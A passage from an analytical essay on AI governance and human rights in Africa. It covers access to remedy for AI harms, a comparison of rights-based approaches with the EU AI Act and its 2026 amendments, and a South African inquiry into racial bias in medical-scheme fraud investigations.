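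Governments have so far favoured training over protection. In the 2026 Index, 72 countries had a framework on reskilling, 39 had one on labour protection, and few addressed the right to organise. In Africa, 65.52% of labour and skills frameworks have been implemented, the only area where the continent beats the global average. Training programmes may account for much of that result, because the category combines workers' rights with skills. Companies give workers even less attention. Only 13% of 200 major technology companies mention effects on jobs or workers in connection with AI, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026).

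### Five steps to a remedy

Equality, privacy and labour rights all depend on access to remedy. Under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state must ensure that a person whose rights were violated has an effective remedy, that a competent authority can decide her claim, and that officials enforce the result. ICTworks reported that few countries in the 2024 Index had mechanisms for redress when AI causes harm. The woman whose loan the bank refused would have to complete five steps, and she could fail at any of them.

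She may not learn that AI was used, because the bank's letter may not mention software. If a government agency had refused her a benefit, 82% of countries would not require it to disclose the system either. Knowing what to ask also helps, but in a survey of 3,095 South Africans, the Global Center on AI Governance found that around two-thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to.

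Transparency and explainability is the Index's strongest indicator, and 58% of countries have some framework on it. But most of the recent AI frameworks are non-binding, so a bank can often refuse to tell a woman why it denied her credit. Even a truthful reason, such as "insufficient credit history", may not explain why women's histories count for less.

To prove harm, the claimant needs to know how the software treated other applicants, and only the bank or the developer has those records. An impact assessment would help, but Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of nearly 3,000 companies showed no sign of conducting any. That study relied on public information and may have missed private assessments, but those don't help a claimant who can't see them. South Africa's equality legislation makes proof easier by requiring the other side to show that it did not discriminate once the complainant makes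 out a basic case.

She may struggle to find a body that can handle her whole complaint, because it involves data, sex discrimination and lending. A data protection authority, a human rights commission and a financial regulator might each have power over one part, and each might send her to the others.

Compensation or a new decision by a person would help the woman the bank's software refused, but neither would change the software. It would keep refusing other women until somebody ordered the bank to correct it or stop using it.

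The third and fifth steps are much harder when the developer is abroad. A local court may be unable to force a foreign company to hand over its test results, and a judgment has little effect against a company with no local assets unless a court in its home country enforces it. Where a local bank bought the software, a fairly simple solution is for lawmakers to make the bank answerable for the decision, so that the applicant never has to sue abroad. The bank can then recover its losses from the developer under their contract.

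That solution fails when there is no local intermediary, as with a foreign social media platform, but a claim may still be possible. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators to pursue Meta in Kenyan courts, despite Meta's argument that those courts had no jurisdiction over it. The ruling did not decide whether the moderators would win or collect any compensation.

### A global framework for redress

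The African Observatory on Responsible AI called a global framework for redress "essential" because AI harms cross borders. It's right that redress is lacking, but the proposal takes up two sentences of its submission and doesn't cover who would hear claims, which law they would apply or how a victim would collect. The Observatory suggested strengthening non-governmental measures in the meantime and named the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which can pay for useful things but can't order a company to change its software.

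Investment law, one of the subjects of Adeleke's doctorate, shows that states can build cross-border enforcement when they want to. A foreign company that wins an arbitration against a state can seek to enforce the award in the courts of more than 170 countries under a 1958 convention. A similar system for people harmed by AI would be legally possible, though the Observatory doesn't make this comparison. The obstacle is that governments that host large AI companies would have to agree to let foreigners bring claims against them.

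Cooperation between regulators is more achievable. The Observatory wants the UN to work with the network of African human rights institutions, and it praises the network of African data protection authorities. If the Kenyan and South African authorities shared evidence about the same lending app, neither would have to start its investigation from scratch, and a foreign company would find it harder to ignore both. This would help people prove their cases, but it would help them much less with collecting compensation.

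### Weak regulators and costly courts

One objection is that these requirements matter little if the regulator has no staff and a lawyer costs more than the loan, and the evidence for it is strong. Internews (2022), an organisation that supports independent media, gathered data protection authorities from 11 African and Latin American countries to discuss their difficulties in setting up and enforcing new laws. Adams and colleagues found that governments, especially in poorer countries, have limited capacity to assess or oversee data sharing with AI developers. The African Observatory on Responsible AI describes a cycle in which African governance initiatives start from zero, run out of money and collapse.

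A risk-based law also needs a working regulator, and perhaps an even better one, since its officials must understand systems before anyone complains. The alternatives therefore share the problem, but that doesn't solve it for a rights-based law.

A stronger reply is that enforcement doesn't have to depend on one person hiring a lawyer. A regulator can open an investigation on its own initiative. If the law gives them standing, a union can bring a complaint for hundreds of moderators, and a women's organisation can do the same for borrowers. These routes cost far less per person than separate lawsuits, and they suit AI well because the same software makes the same mistake many times. But they need organised groups that can take part in the process, and only 36 of the 135 countries in the 2026 Index had working mechanisms for civil society to take part in AI governance.

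Some evidence suggests that enforcement changes behaviour. According to Adams and colleagues, the National Health Service and DeepMind gave considerably more attention to consent and ethics in the further agreements they made after the sanctions over the kidney app. But this happened in a rich country with established regulators and press coverage of the story, and it came too late for the 1.6 million patients. In a country without those advantages, the objection largely holds for rights that a person must enforce alone. Funding a regulator's investigators there would probably help the refused applicant more than adding another right to the statute.

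## How the approach compares with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 relies mainly on regulators rather than individual claims for enforcement, and lawmakers in several African countries have used it as a model. Adeleke does not appear to have published a view of the Act. Any comparison therefore has to apply the position in his joint texts and the Center's work to the Act, and the conclusions are not his.

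### How the Act works

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Global Developments in AI Regulation*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, lists the four resulting levels: banned, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk.

The bans cover practices such as social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring workers' emotions. Some have exceptions, most notably for police use of live facial recognition. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer who never intended such output still breaks the law if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system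 lacks reasonable safeguards.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The areas include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and the listed uses include credit scoring. The developer must manage risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The "deployer", such as a bank that uses the software, must assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is used in decisions about them.

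Developers do most of the checking themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment. If a system in a listed area does not profile people, its developer may also conclude that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must document that assessment, which authorities can request, and enter the system in an EU database. The entry must name the exemption claimed, but since July 2026 it no longer has to summarise the reasons.

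Below the high-risk level, the main duties concern transparency. Chatbot providers must ensure users are told they are dealing with a machine, and people who publish deepfakes must label them. Most other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that companies build many products on. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a copy of the amended text.

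### Rights provisions and current status

The Act gives rights a more direct role in three places. One is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing must complete one before they first use a high-risk system. In it, they describe who will be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority, but a private company doesn't have to publish them or consult the people affected.

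The Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to rule on it or compensate the complainant. Finally, if a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects a person, the deployer must, if asked, explain to her the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

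Much of this is not yet in operation, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules.

| Part of the Act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | Eight in force since February 2025; the two new ones since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Transparency | In force since August 2026; developers of older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
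| Complaint to an authority | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including the rights impact assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision | Formally in force since August 2026, but it relies on a high-risk classification that starts in December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Even after the high-risk rules take effect in 2027, they won't apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. But a European bank could keep using its 2026 credit-scoring model for years without taking on these duties, and a woman refused credit because of her score would probably have no right to an explanation under the Act. She would have to rely on EU data protection law, which already entitles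 people to meaningful information about automated decisions.

### Where the two approaches differ

A rights-based approach imposes a duty when the conduct of a state or company affects somebody's rights, whatever technology it used, while most duties under the Act depend on what the developer intends the system to do. This makes the Act more predictable. A developer can consult Annex III before writing any code, but often can't know in advance how a court will apply the right to equality.

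Both approaches rely on companies to assess themselves first, through due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles or through the Act's risk management. They differ more in who can correct a poor assessment. Under Adeleke's approach, a court or human rights commission can correct it at the request of the person harmed, while the Act leaves this to regulators. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that the Act delegates critical tasks to developers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". The European Union has since strengthened one check, which lets equality bodies and other public defenders of rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The authority must request them from the company if necessary. An equality body could use this power to get evidence that a single applicant can't.

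Both approaches allow some rights to be limited. Human rights law forbids torture absolutely but allows proportionate limits on privacy. The Act requires the developer to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". That judgment covers the whole system, whereas a human rights claim concerns one person. A model that wrongly rejects a few women in every thousand might pass as acceptable, and each of those women could still argue that she was discriminated against. The Act doesn't prevent that argument, but it helps her make it only if the system is on its high-risk list.

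The two approaches differ most on systems that the Act does not list as high-risk. Developers and users of these systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where strictly necessary, but the provision "does not create any obligation" to do so. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Human rights treaties contain no such blanket exemption. This matters in Africa, where some of the most disputed systems belong to the security services. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda, where the police credited their cameras with more than 836 arrests.

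The Act allows more people to complain, including campaigners who have suffered no harm. Human rights bodies often require a victim, although the African Commission also accepts complaints from organisations. A victim who wins a human rights case can expect a finding and perhaps redress, but the Act doesn't guarantee either to people who complain.

### Racial discrimination in medical schemes

The Observatory's submission to the UN cites a South African inquiry that is a good test of the two approaches. In 2019, associations of black health practitioners complained that medical schemes (non-profit health insurers) and their administrators were singling out the associations' members in fraud investigations. A scheme that suspects fraud can withhold payments or reclaim money already paid, which can ruin a small practice. The Council for Medical Schemes, the industry's regulator, appointed a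 panel led by the advocate Tembeka Ngcukaitobi.

The panel's statistician inferred practitioners' race from their surnames and compared outcomes between 2012 and 2019. According to the interim report of January 2021, Discovery was 35% more likely to find fraud, waste or abuse by black practitioners than by others, and the Government Employees Medical Scheme was 80% more likely. The panel found no explicit racial bias in the schemes' algorithms, but its final report, in July 2025, concluded that the outcomes were racially discriminatory. The schemes disputed the analysis. Surnames are an imperfect guide to race, though random errors in classifying practitioners usually hide a difference rather than create one.

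The Act would apply only if the software counted as AI. The Act's definition of AI requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes simple rules written by people, such as "flag anyone who bills for more than 60 patients a day". Software that learned suspicious patterns from past claims would qualify.

That software would probably still not be high-risk. Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but investigating a doctor's bills is neither. It covers decisions by public authorities, or on their behalf, about who receives public benefits and services, but the people under suspicion here are practitioners claiming payment. It also covers credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The best argument for including the software comes from the section on employment, which covers systems that monitor behaviour in "work-related"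 contractual relationships. A practitioner paid by a scheme could be said to have such a relationship, but that would be a broad reading of a provision aimed mainly at employers and online work platforms. So a model that a scheme used to price policies would be high-risk, while one it used to look for fraud in the same claims data probably wouldn't be.

A rights-based approach avoids this problem. A large racial gap in outcomes is enough to require a justification from the schemes, whether the cause was a learning algorithm, a fixed rule or a prejudiced investigator, so the panel didn't need to know exactly which. But six years passed between the complaints and the final report, and the practices under investigation went back to 2012. If the law had required a bias test before the schemes used the software, as the Act will for systems on its list, they might have found the gap before practitioners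 lost money.

A separate EU directive against racial discrimination would give such practitioners some protection. A fair comparison with Adeleke's approach has to include this directive and EU data protection law, which form a mixed system with the AI Act. A country that copied only the Act would adopt the part that gives individuals the least protection.

### The dispute over risk tiers

In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi make the most direct case against the Act's design. They contrast the Act with EU data protection law, which gives people rights over their data whether or not a legislator has labelled the use risky. They argue that abandoning this approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. They also expect the Act's design to spread, because other countries often model their laws on the EU's.

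Pavlidis reads the same law very differently in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*. He argues that fundamental rights are central to the Act and serve as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" throughout a system's life. The Act's text partly supports him. A risk to fundamental rights can make a system high-risk, and a breach of the laws that protect those rights counts as a "serious incident", as do deaths and damage to critical infrastructure.

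The Act's history helps to explain the disagreement. Gianclaudio Malgieri recalls in *A Global South perspective on AI governance* (2024), a transcript from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, that the European Commission first proposed the Act as product safety law, and the European Parliament and the member states then added fundamental rights. He thinks the Act protects human rights but is "not the tool for individual rights". This seems right. Pavlidis shows that rights influenced what companies must do, but Leufer and Hidvegi have the better argument about what a person can do when a company fails to comply. At the same event, Jenny Domino, who works for Meta's Oversight Board but spoke for herself, said that a focus on risk tends to draw attention away from rights, and saw the same weakness in draft Asian laws.

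Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the Act from the opposite direction. He thinks regulation should be risk-based and that the Act often isn't. His objections include its failure to weigh risks against benefits, its limited reliance on evidence, and its use of risk categories that legislators fixed in advance.

The medical schemes case supports his last objection, since a closed list can miss harmful systems as easily as it can include harmless ones. A rights lawyer would agree but would resist weighing benefits against harms. Fraud detection saves schemes money and may lower everyone's premiums. If a regulator could weigh those savings against the harm to black practitioners, a large enough saving might excuse the discrimination. Under human rights law, the schemes would have to show that the difference in treatment was necessary, and cost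 alone rarely justifies treating people differently by race.

### Rights, risks and harms that have not happened yet

In practice, the two approaches overlap. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe, which is a form of ranking by risk. Global Partners Digital, a London organisation that works on human rights and technology, puts a risk-based step inside a rights-based policy.

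The African safety agenda that Adeleke co-signed with Segun and colleagues in 2025 groups risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, following the *International AI Safety Report*. The first of its five recommendations is a human rights-based approach, with strong legal safeguards from governments and the participation of affected communities. The others are an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum. The forum would draft model regulations and negotiate collectively with technology companies.

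In this plan, human rights determine what African governments should protect, and research on risks helps them decide where to look first. This division is sensible, and it is hard to read Adeleke as demanding a strict choice between rights-based and risk-based approaches. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the 2024 Global Index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, so the plan has little existing work to build on.

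A rights-based approach is hard to apply to severe harms that have not yet happened. Suppose a new AI model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Before an attack, nobody could claim that the model had violated their right to life, and compensation afterwards would be of little use. In principle, human rights law can address such threats, because the UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as requiring states to act against those that are reasonably foreseeable. A government that ignored credible warnings could therefore be in breach before anyone died. But the right to life doesn't specify which models a regulator should test, how to test them or what result should stop a release.

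The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, but these duties apply before anyone is harmed, and a rights-based approach would need similar ones.

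Segun and colleagues do not supply the missing detail. They include existential harm in their definition of AI safety but focus mostly on present dangers such as surveillance, disinformation and job losses. Under "loss of control", they discuss armed groups hijacking military systems, not AI that escapes human control. Their proposed institute would try to evaluate the most advanced models, but they acknowledge that a shortage of computing power makes this difficult. Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.

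### Should African states copy the Act?

Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, writing for Spill, argue that laws designed for "mature digital markets" and well-resourced regulators do not transfer easily to countries with neither. Events since then have strengthened their argument. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Some of the richest countries in the world could not prepare in two years, so a poorer country that copies the whole system may end up with a law that nobody can apply.

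The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is risk-based and drew on European work, but the South African lawyer Lufuno Tshikalange told the IGF session that it avoids "copy and paste" in order to address inequality, poverty and unemployment.

An imperfect copy of the EU Act might still be an improvement in a country where the alternative is no law at all. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) found that African governments' speeches, statements and strategies showed great interest in AI's opportunities but comparatively little in its safety. African states also can't rely on the Act itself to protect their residents, because it covers affected people only if they are located in the EU. If a lender in Nairobi uses European software to refuse a Kenyan applicant a loan, she has no claim under the Act.

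Some parts of the EU AI Act would take fairly few resources to adopt. A ban on social scoring, for example, needs no technical standards or certification bodies. An African regulator could also require a foreign developer to hand over the technical file it already keeps for European authorities, which would spare the regulator some of the work of testing the system itself.

Other parts of the Act would have to change to meet the demands of a rights-based approach. The right to an explanation should cover any automated decision with serious effects, whether or not the Act lists it, and authorities should have to rule on the complaints they receive. *Democratic AI governance*, an article on Africa and the European experience, also notes that the Act has no mechanism for citizens to express their views on AI policy.

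Parliaments could make many of these changes without a new AI statute. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, and amending one is usually easier than building European-style product regulation. Such an amendment would also add work for authorities that already struggle to enforce existing law. A government with a small budget might therefore do best to put the rights to explanation and complaint in its data protection law and require advance testing only for the few systems whose mistakes are hardest to reverse, such as those that decide who receives food aid or whom the police arrest.
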